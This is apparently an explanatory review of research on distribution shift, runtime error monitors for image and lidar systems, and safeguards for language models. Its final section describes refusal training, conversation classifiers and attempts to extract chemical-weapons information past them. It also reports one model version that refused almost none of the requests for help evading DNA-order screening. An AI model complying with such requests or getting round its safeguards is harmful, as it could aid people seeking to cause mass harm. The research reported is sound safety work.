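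Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Eighty-six had special protection, such as adversarial training or corruption-based augmentation, and 30 had much more training data than usual. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that an earlier study had collected by closely following the original ImageNet procedure. Almost none of the protected models beat the trend on ImageNetV2. The models that did beat it had extra data, but they gained only about one or two points, and another model with 300 times the usual amount of data gained nothing. Resistance to artificial noise, blur and weather correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

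Effective robustness can also be misleading when a method lowers ordinary accuracy. On video frames that people can barely tell apart, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points more accurate than the trend predicted. But those built on ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate under the shift than the same network without adversarial training. Their effective robustness was positive only because the trend predicted even worse results for models with such low ordinary accuracy.

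The specialised methods did better on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. DeepAugment combined with AugMix beat the trend by 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained model beat it by 22.7. That model was 5.7 points more accurate on the renditions than its counterpart without adversarial training. The best model trained on extra data beat the trend by 29.1 points.

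### How far ordinary accuracy predicts the rest

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether the trend holds beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and measured each model's accuracy before and after a shift in the data. When they rescaled the two accuracies and plotted them against each other, the points often lay close to a straight line. Accuracy before the shift explained 99.6% of the variation among models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on satellite images from later years, even though the satellite score was accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world.

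Increasing model size, training for longer and adding more data from the same source moved models along the line but not above it. These generic improvements therefore reduced errors under these shifts, but some loss of accuracy remained.

The trend did not hold on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals in which a network has to find breast cancer that has spread. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Strong data augmentation reduced this variation considerably but did not remove it.

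### Why CLIP lost less accuracy

In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, seemed to have overcome much of the problem. Its accuracy dropped by about 6 points on ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for typical ImageNet models. The smaller drop could have come from CLIP's size, its captions, its loss function or the variety of its images.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested these explanations separately. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained one network on the captions and another on the usual labels. Both networks followed the same trend, so the captions did not help. They then used 15 million varied photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, on which CLIP training does give effective robustness.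 A network that learned mainly from the images, with labels for about 11% of them, did almost as well as CLIP. Its average accuracy under shift was 18.8%, against CLIP's 19.9%, and its ordinary accuracy was 35.7%, against 37.9%. Earlier experiments had already shown that more images from the same source don't improve effective robustness, which left the variety of the images as the main cause.

Varied training data might help by teaching a network features that work in unfamiliar conditions, or just by making fewer conditions unfamiliar. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to tell these explanations apart by removing drawings, paintings and similar renditions from a large web collection. They trained CLIP models on sets of 57 million images each and tested them on cleaned benchmarks.

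| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Most of CLIP's success with renditions thus came from having renditions in its training data. The model trained only on photographs was still as robust as the others to new kinds of photograph, so variety within one domain can be enough for milder changes. A car maker therefore has good reason to collect data in snow rather than rely on a huge dataset without it.

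### Newer comparisons

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support DomainBed's warning about weak baselines, although some specialised methods now do better than those of 2020. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran IB-ERM on TerraIncognita. The method's published accuracy was 56.4%, compared with a published baseline of 46.1%, but in the rerun it scored 50.3% and standard training scored 49.0%. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports larger gains over standard training: 5.9 points on TerraIncognita, 3.5 on DomainNet and 2.7 on a third dataset. However, these results are for the paper's own method, and IB-ERM's published gain shrank when someone else reran it.

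In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared methods for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound, under standardised conditions. They trained 7,402 networks and searched for each method's settings in the same way. They call the gains of the specialised methods marginal, and no method was best in every test. MBCD, for instance, was often the best at recognising activities in kitchens but came last at diagnosing motor faults.

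On their averages, the specialised methods did better than that verdict suggests. One method, MOOSA, trains the network on extra tasks, such as translating one kind of input into another. Three members of the team had developed MOOSA, so this is not an independent test of it. It was more accurate than standard training in all ten comparisons with several training domains, by between 1 and 8 points. The largest gain was on motor faults, where MOOSA scored 78.2% and standard training 69.9%. A network trained on data from the target conditions scored 99.9%, so having the right data still helped far more than using the best algorithm.

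Better starting models have also made some of the old tests less informative. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, trained on pooled data, averages 95.0% accuracy on PACS, compared with 85.7% for standard training in DomainBed. The paper's specialised method usually improves on the simple classifier but makes little or no difference with the largest models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that such tests may be too easy for large models, whose original training data may have included similar pictures.

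Specialised methods don't necessarily help large models handle harder shifts. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), classifiers that use a language model to recognise malicious prompts lost 8.4 points of accuracy on collections of prompts that weren't in their training data. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The remedies weren't tuned exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

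### Hospitals and roads

Medical images are a harder test of whether scale is enough. Pathologists now build specific diagnostic tools on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of tissue images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of these models. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from, and tools built on them tended to confuse one type of cancer with other types from the same centre.

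*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later analysis of 20 such models by Kömen and colleagues. Models trained on more data were generally more robust (correlation 0.69), but none was fully robust. Specialised corrections for differences in staining and between image batches didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres either.

Building knowledge of the task into a network can help. Tissue on a slide has no right way up, so *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) tested a network designed to account for 90-degree rotations of the image. On Camelyon17, it was 2.25 points more accurate overall than the ordinary version and did better on nine of ten slides from unseen hospitals. Across the paper's datasets, the advantage was larger with less training data. The method is generic by the form test, but it uses an engineer's understanding of the images rather than more images.

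*Dino-Diffusion Modular Designs Bridge the Cross-Domain Gap in Autonomous Parking* (2025) says that training in varied weather is the most effective way to handle changes in conditions, but that the amount of data required becomes impractical as tasks such as parking are added. Specialised methods can also build on a foundation model, as in *See Less, Drive Better* (2026), where a driving system used only a random selection of the image patches that such a model had processed. The system was trained in the countryside on dry summer days, and in other scenes, seasons and weather it did 6% better on average than the previous best method.

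Many driving results don't show whether safety-specific methods handle changes in the input data better, because the usual test on the nuScenes dataset uses scenes from both Singapore and Boston for training and evaluation. *CityGen* (2026) proposes training only on Singapore and testing only on Boston.

### Rare groups and misleading clues

A network can fail almost every time on one group even when its average accuracy is much higher. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested this on census records after a shift in people's education. A network trained the standard way was right 55% of the time on average but only 8% of the time for the worst group. Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy to 56%, and the paper's own variant raised it to 61%. No specialised method in DomainBed produced a gain close to that size. Group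 DRO did poorly there partly because DomainBed measured average accuracy in new domains, while the method protects groups already in the training data.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes earlier work in which large networks trained with Group DRO fitted every training example but still failed on the worst group in testing. Once the loss is near zero for all groups, the method has almost no differences in loss left to rebalance. Strong regularisation, a generic tool, restored Group DRO's benefit.

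Engineers also need enough examples of the rare group to choose settings. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), minority groups had only two examples each, so a bad model could look good by getting both right by chance. The make-up of a rare group can also shift. When this happened on a dataset of celebrity faces in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one method's accuracy on the worst group, which had been very good, fell by about 35%.

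Generic improvement can lower accuracy on changed data if a network relies on a misleading clue. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives an example in which most training photographs of cows show pasture and most of camels show sand, so a network may take any animal on grass for a cow. Learning this clue more thoroughly raises ordinary accuracy but causes more errors on camels in a field. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the usual trend, in which accuracy on changed data rises with ordinary accuracy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most popular benchmarks contain no harmful change in such clues, which would explain why standard training does well on them.

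Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found subsets of existing benchmarks where models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse under the shift. They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on a new one. On all 71,433 images from the new system, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy at the old hospitals. But on a subset of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60. The models with better overall results did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest.

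An algorithm found this subset by searching for one that reversed the trend, so some reversal was expected. However, the team checked the result on models not used in the search, and random subsets of the same size kept the positive trend. The size of the subset also depends on the dataset. In PACS, a comparable reversal appeared in only 6% of the test images. For the X-rays, choosing the model with the best ordinary accuracy would be a mistake for many patients. The experiment did not test whether a specialised method would serve those patients better.

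## Experiments on runtime monitors

No training method removes every error, so engineers can add a runtime monitor that tries to catch the remaining ones during operation. The baseline is a threshold on softmax confidence, which needs only the network's own output. More complex monitors have rarely been much better at catching the errors of image classifiers. They are more useful when an object detector misses an object entirely, but they raise many false alarms.

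### What monitors look for

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, group monitors by the problem they are meant to detect:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain. It applies fixed rules, often to data from other sensors. On a landing aircraft, for example, it can compare the plane's position and tilt with permitted ranges. The rules are simple enough for engineers to verify.
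- An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data, such as an unusually bright image. It can do this before the network has processed the input.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that this particular network is making an error. A network's scope is the set of inputs it gets right, so two networks trained on the same data can have different scopes. The monitor examines the network's internal values or its output.

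Many researchers use the term "out-of-distribution detector" more loosely and also apply it to methods that examine the network's internal values. The algorithms are often the same, but some researchers test them on unfamiliar inputs and others test them on wrong answers.

### How the algorithms work

The simplest algorithm is a threshold on softmax confidence. A classifier's last layer computes a raw score $a_c$ for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

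$$v_c=\frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}.$$

The largest of these numbers is the softmax confidence. If the raw scores for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1, the classifier answers "cat" with 84% confidence. If the scores are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, its confidence is 55%. A monitor with a threshold of 70% accepts the first answer and rejects the second. Engineers can choose the threshold by counting how many right and wrong answers each possible threshold would reject on held-out images.

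Softmax confidence is usually too high. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that training labels assign all the probability to the correct class, which pushes networks towards overconfidence. But a monitor only needs confidence scores that rank answers correctly by risk. Suppose a network reports 95% confidence when its true chance of being right is 50%, and 98% when its true chance is 80%. Both scores are too high, but the riskier answer still has the lower one, so a higher threshold can compensate for the overconfidence.

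Distance monitors treat the network's features for an image as a point in a space with many dimensions, and measure how far it lies from the points of the training images. One version uses the distance to the fifth-nearest training image. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, first calculates the centre $\mu$ of each class and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how widely the class spreads in each direction. The distance of a new point $z$ from the class is then

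$$d=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

This distance is, in effect, measured in standard deviations. If a class has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 3 in another, a point 3 units from the centre is three standard deviations away in the first direction but only one in the second. The monitor rejects an image that is too far from every class.

Box abstraction records the range of each neuron's activation over the training images. Suppose one neuron's values lay between 0.2 and 0.9 and another's between 1.1 and 1.8. These ranges form a rectangle, or a box if there are more neurons. The monitor rejects a new image with activations of 0.5 and 2.4 because it falls outside the rectangle. One large box may contain a lot of empty space, so engineers often group the training points first and draw a smaller box around each group. An image then passes if it falls inside any of the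 boxes.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Researchers often judge a monitor by how well it recognises unfamiliar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues against this because unfamiliar inputs are not the same set as the inputs a network gets wrong. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs makes the system less useful when it rejects ones the network would have got right, and it misses the network's errors on familiar inputs.

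One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 80.4% after they doubled the brightness. Suppose we run a perfect detector of brightened images on 10,000 images of each kind. It would reject all the brightened images, including 8,040 that the network gets right, and accept the 630 ordinary images that the network gets wrong. It would therefore catch only 76% of the network's 2,590 errors. It's also unclear how bright an image must be to count as unfamiliar, while a wrong answer is easy to define.

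Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of unfamiliar images for two networks and 27 test sets, which contained new classes, altered images or adversarial attacks. With new classes, the network's answers about the unfamiliar images were all bound to be wrong, but the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in at least half of the tests. It missed more on the altered images and attacks.

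The choice of test also affected which of six real monitors looked best. Box abstraction caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should include unfamiliar inputs in their tests but score monitors on the errors they catch. They also suggest building the boxes only from training images that the network classifies correctly. In their experiments, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no effect on false alarms.

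### Measuring a monitor

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that cover both the benefits and the costs of a monitor. When Dario and colleagues apply them to single images, they divide each count by the total number of images:

- Safety gain is the number of wrong answers the monitor rejects, divided by all images.
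- Residual hazard is the number of wrong answers it accepts, divided by all images.
- Availability cost is the number of correct answers it rejects, divided by all images.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate without a monitor.

Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and an added monitor rejects 60 of those along with 90 correct answers. That leaves 40 errors among 850 accepted images, so the error rate falls from 10% to 4.7%. To judge whether the monitor was worth adding, we have to compare it with a softmax threshold that also rejects 150 images. The table includes a case where softmax confidence predicts errors well and one where it predicts them poorly.

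| Method, each rejecting 150 images | Errors rejected | Correct answers rejected | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added monitor | 60 | 90 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Softmax threshold, good guide | 65 | 85 | 0.065 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| Softmax threshold, poor guide | 40 | 110 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.110 |
| Random choice | 15 | 135 | 0.015 | 0.085 | 0.135 |

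If softmax predicts errors well, adding the monitor makes the system worse than using softmax alone, although the monitor is still much better than chance. If softmax predicts errors poorly, the monitor stops 20 more errors than softmax does and rejects 20 fewer correct answers. When two methods reject the same number of images, the one that catches more errors is better on all three measures.

The measures treat all errors alike unless someone decides which ones matter. Aravantinos and Schlicht propose that engineers first list dangerous faults, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and then measure how many of each kind the monitor catches. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, describes tests of the whole system in which researchers run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous situations it prevented and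 the times it intervened unnecessarily.

### The softmax baseline in 2022

Researchers had developed many monitors by 2022 but had seldom compared them under the same conditions. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested methods from four research fields on six image datasets. The tests included ordinary images, corrupted ones, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. The paper calculated each method's error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible thresholds.

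None of the established methods beat softmax confidence across the whole range of failures. The next table compares softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance, using vision transformers for both.

| Test | Average error, softmax confidence | Average error, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, ordinary test | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| Wildlife photographs, shifted conditions | 7.1% | 17.0% |
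| CIFAR-10 images with corruptions | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 network shown new classes from TinyImageNet | 20.8% | 18.5% |

The distance monitor did better only in the last test, where the network received pictures of things it had never learned to recognize. Other out-of-distribution methods followed a similar pattern. In some tests, however, the best version of the softmax baseline took extra computation, because it averaged 50 runs of the network, each with some neurons randomly switched off.

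Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can put the baseline, softmax confidence, at a disadvantage. When a network is very sure of several answers, a computer may round all their confidences to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. The study measured rankings with the AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, storing the numbers more precisely raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.86 to 0.95. Some earlier studies may therefore have made new monitors look better than they were.

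In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) reached the same conclusion about medical images. They compared nine confidence scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. No score consistently beat softmax confidence. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but were not consistently better at picking out the remaining errors. Even with a threshold that rejected 20% of the correct answers, every method, including softmax, missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

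### Newer tests on classifiers

These results are four years old, and newer tests only partly confirm them. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and notes that elaborate scores rarely outperform softmax at detecting failures. *ShiftGuard* (2026) adds a small experiment, run only once, with a ten-class image classifier. Distance in feature space was worse than softmax confidence at ranking the errors, and combining the two was worse than using confidence alone. The most common errors were confusing cats and dogs. A dog that resembles a cat may lie close to the training images of cats, which would explain why distance worked poorly.

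Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report the strongest result in favour of an added monitor. Softmax confidence hardly responds to changes in an image's features along some directions. Their method, CANARY, measures how typical the features are of the predicted class along those directions. They tested it on five types of network under many kinds of shift, and chose all settings using only ordinary data. CANARY did at least as well as softmax confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons, and its deficit in the other three could be due to chance.

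"At least as well" includes ties, and the improvement was small where softmax already worked well. The largest gains came on natural shifts, such as drawings of objects or photographs from unusual angles. Shin and Kim tested their own method, so an independent comparison would be valuable. Still, the 2022 finding that no method beats softmax across realistic failures may no longer hold.

### Detecting a runway

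The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues tests all three types of monitor on the same task. A network has to find the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. The images come from LARD, a public dataset made largely with Google Earth. Only 64% of its 12,212 synthetic training images met the team's definition of the operating conditions, and the team discarded the rest. The team then adapted YOLOv5-n, a small and fast object detector, using 6,410 images for training and 1,458 for validation.

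The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. A detection counted as correct only if the predicted and true boxes shared at least 70% of their combined area. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. By this strict standard, the detector got 20.2% of the images wrong.

The operating-conditions monitor checked the aircraft's distance, approach angles and tilt. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values compared with the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor used box abstraction on the detector's last layer and built the boxes only from correct detections. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

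| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Box abstraction | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions + out-of-distribution | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
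| Operating conditions + box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| Out-of-distribution + box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as a sign that they complement each other. But they also rejected 41% of all the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The error rate fell only slightly, from 20.2% on all the images to 17.7% on the accepted ones. The first two monitors performed so close to random rejection that the difference could be due to chance. Only box abstraction was clearly better, catching almost twice as many errors as rejecting the same number of images at random would have.

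The team then applied five kinds of corruption to the images, each at three levels of severity, which gave 15 settings with 2,212 images each. The corruption did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the operating-conditions monitor could not detect it, and the team left that monitor out. All figures in the next table are percentages of all images in the setting.

| Corruption and severity | Detector wrong | Out-of-distribution: errors rejected | Out-of-distribution: correct rejected | Box: errors rejected | Box: correct rejected |
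|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1 | 28.1 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| Brightness 2 | 45.1 | 44.6 | 53.7 | 12.8 | 9.0 |
| Brightness 3 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Defocus blur 1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 26.7 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Defocus blur 2 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 57.9 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Defocus blur 3 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Fog 1 | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Fog 2 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 58.7 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
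| Fog 3 | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur 1 | 27.2 | 5.2 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| Frosted blur 2 | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Frosted blur 3 | 40.7 | 28.4 | 43.3 | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| Gaussian noise 1 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Gaussian noise 2 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 3.7 | 14.6 |
| Gaussian noise 3 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

The out-of-distribution monitor let no errors through in six settings, but only because it rejected practically every image. In the other settings, it was poor at predicting which images the detector would get wrong. In light fog, for example, it rejected 40% of all images and 37% of those the detector got wrong. It recognised corruption, as it was built to do. Rejecting most images makes sense under the heaviest noise, where the detector was wrong four times out of five, but less so in moderate fog, where the monitor rejected 79%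 of the images although the detector got only 26% wrong. Dario and colleagues consider such rejection rates acceptable because these corruptions are rare in practice.

Box abstraction caught few errors on the corrupted images. Under the heaviest noise, it rejected 46% of the correct answers but only 6% of the wrong ones. It probably missed most errors because it examines the boxes the detector reports, so it has nothing to check when the detector finds no runway.

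That weakness suggests a simpler monitor, which would reject any image with no detection. Every test image contains a runway, so this rule would never raise a false alarm here. On the uncorrupted images, the reported precision and recall imply about 484 missed runways and 260 false detections, so at least 224 of the misses (484 minus 260), or 10% of all images, had no detection at all. The rule would catch about as many errors as all three monitors together. This estimate is rough because the reported figures are slightly inconsistent. The 484 misses would be 21.9% of the images, more than the reported error rate of 20.2%. Dario and colleagues did not test this rule or a monitor based on the detector's confidence, so the experiment can't show that the added monitors were worth having.

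### Missed objects on the road

An image from a road camera may contain no object to detect. If a detector misses a pedestrian, it usually outputs nothing at that spot, so there is no low confidence score to serve as a warning. Added monitors have their clearest advantage over the network's own confidence for such misses.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested this with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Their monitor summarises an existing detector's activations over four successive scans, covering 1.5 seconds. They trained it on 22,507 scans, each labelled by whether the detector had missed a road user in the area ahead of the car. The detector missed at least one road user in 918 of the 6,019 test scans.

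| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate when catching 95% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance to nearest training scans | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| TRIM, four scans | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The same monitor with only one scan scored 0.686, so most of the improvement came from looking inside the detector rather than from following the scene over time. The confidence baseline did worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because scans with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and the detector usually assigns high confidence to at least one of them. Such a weak baseline is easy to beat. Reversing it, so that high confidence triggers the alarm, would give an AUROC of 0.564. TRIM would still be well ahead, but by about half as much.

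In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) use a monitor to check whether a camera-based detector has missed any people. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general vision model trained on unlabelled images. It turns each set of features into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small when the detector has found everyone and large when it has missed someone.

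Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in a standard test set. With the monitor's threshold set to give 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. Monitors that only detected unfamiliar features raised the figure slightly, to between 65.1% and 65.5%, but they were not trained on labelled failures. With a simpler monitor that used DINO's features and the same labels as the first monitor, the figure was 69.1%.

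The advantage shrank on drawings, paintings, tattoos and images with bad weather. On average, the monitor raised the share of people found from 29.1% to 34.2%, while using distance to the nearest training images instead raised it to 32.8%. In bad weather, the condition most relevant to driving, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in images that the monitor accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues did not include the detector's own confidence in the comparison, and their monitor requires running a second large network on every image.

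An earlier driving monitor was much less successful. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) learned readable rules that predict errors from the weather, road type, time of day and image quality. They counted a missed object as hazardous if it was in the car's path. They compared their monitor with several standard classifiers trained on the same information.

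| Monitor | Safety gain, hazardous misses | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Readable rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor improves safety while keeping the system available. The system did stay available, but the monitor caught none of the hazardous misses. They argue that there was little left to gain because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses, but only by also rejecting 77% of all images when nothing hazardous had happened.

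These figures should be treated with caution because the test included only about a dozen hazardous misses and the table is inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but their sum ranges from 0.0038 to 0.0057. The rules are also useful as a readable description of where the detector works, which the measures don't capture.

### What false alarms cost

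Whether a monitor is worth using depends on how bad an error is compared with a false alarm, which rejects a correct answer. In the runway experiment, box abstraction rejected 1.7 correct answers for each error it caught, so using it makes sense only if an error is more than 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. It accepted 4.5 correct answers for each error it missed, so if an error is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm, it would be better to reject every image and not use the detector at all.

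| Monitor | Share of errors caught | False alarms per error caught | Correct answers per error among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, box abstraction | 20% | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Runway, all three monitors | 48% | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Lidar, TRIM set to catch half | 50% | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| Lidar, TRIM set to catch 95% | 95% | 4.4 | 27 |
| Driving, neural network, hazardous misses | 85% | 160 | 260 |

TRIM is useful over the widest range, and it works better with a stricter threshold when errors are very harmful. But even when it catches only half of the failures, it raises a false alarm about every two and a half seconds on average, given the lidar data's two labelled scans per second. A car can't brake or hand control to its driver that often. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend TRIM as one source of evidence among several, not as a safety mechanism on its own. Dario and colleagues likewise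 judge that their monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

A hospital can tolerate more false alarms because a rejected scan goes to a doctor who might have read it anyway. Softmax confidence is also most useful there, since a classifier gives an answer and a confidence for every scan.

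## Experiments on safeguards for language models

Image classifiers usually do harm through their errors, but a language model can also do harm by correctly answering someone who wants to hurt people. Improving a model's general abilities can therefore make it more dangerous, so developers add safeguards that stop it from using some of them. Separate classifiers that check the conversation have the strongest experimental support. In one experiment, they cut the success rate of attempts to extract chemical-weapons information from 86% to under 5% while refusing few additional ordinary requests. Training the model itself to refuse works well on direct requests for harmful help but has been much less effective against people who try to get around it.

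### General post-training

A language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. In instruction tuning, they collect requests with good answers and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. They also use human preferences, because people can compare two answers faster than they can write a good one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts which one people will choose:

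$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores.

Both steps are generic because they raise the average quality of answers and deal with harm only if developers include it in the examples. Developers call a model "helpful-only" if it was trained this way and never taught to refuse anything. Such a model is the natural baseline for measuring what a safeguard adds.

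### Refusal training and policy reasoning

Refusal training uses the same two steps with different data. Developers add dangerous requests and make a refusal the correct or preferred answer. They also add harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the model doesn't learn to refuse those too. The procedure is ordinary post-training, but it passes the form test because developers choose examples that mark certain outcomes as unacceptable.

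In deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, the model also learns to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. *STAR-1* (2025) gives a recipe for this. It divides dangerous requests into eight categories, such as privacy and personal data, and provides a policy for each, with an objective and rules for responding. A "teacher" model receives a request with the matching policy, works through which rules apply, and writes an answer. Developers then train another model on about 1,000 of these examples, including the reasoning. The trained model is meant to identify the relevant policy and apply it on its own.

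In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), larger teacher models gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, so a developer with a better general model can also produce better safety examples for this method.

However, a better model does not automatically refuse harmful requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of an OpenAI model with different safeguards. One of its benchmarks contains requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders.

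| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| All production safeguards | 100% |

With the classifiers off, any refusals had to come from the model itself. OpenAI's earlier models had refused every request in this situation, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none. This drop in refusals did not reflect a new ability, because the two generations did about equally well on the task without safeguards (69.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72.8% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra).

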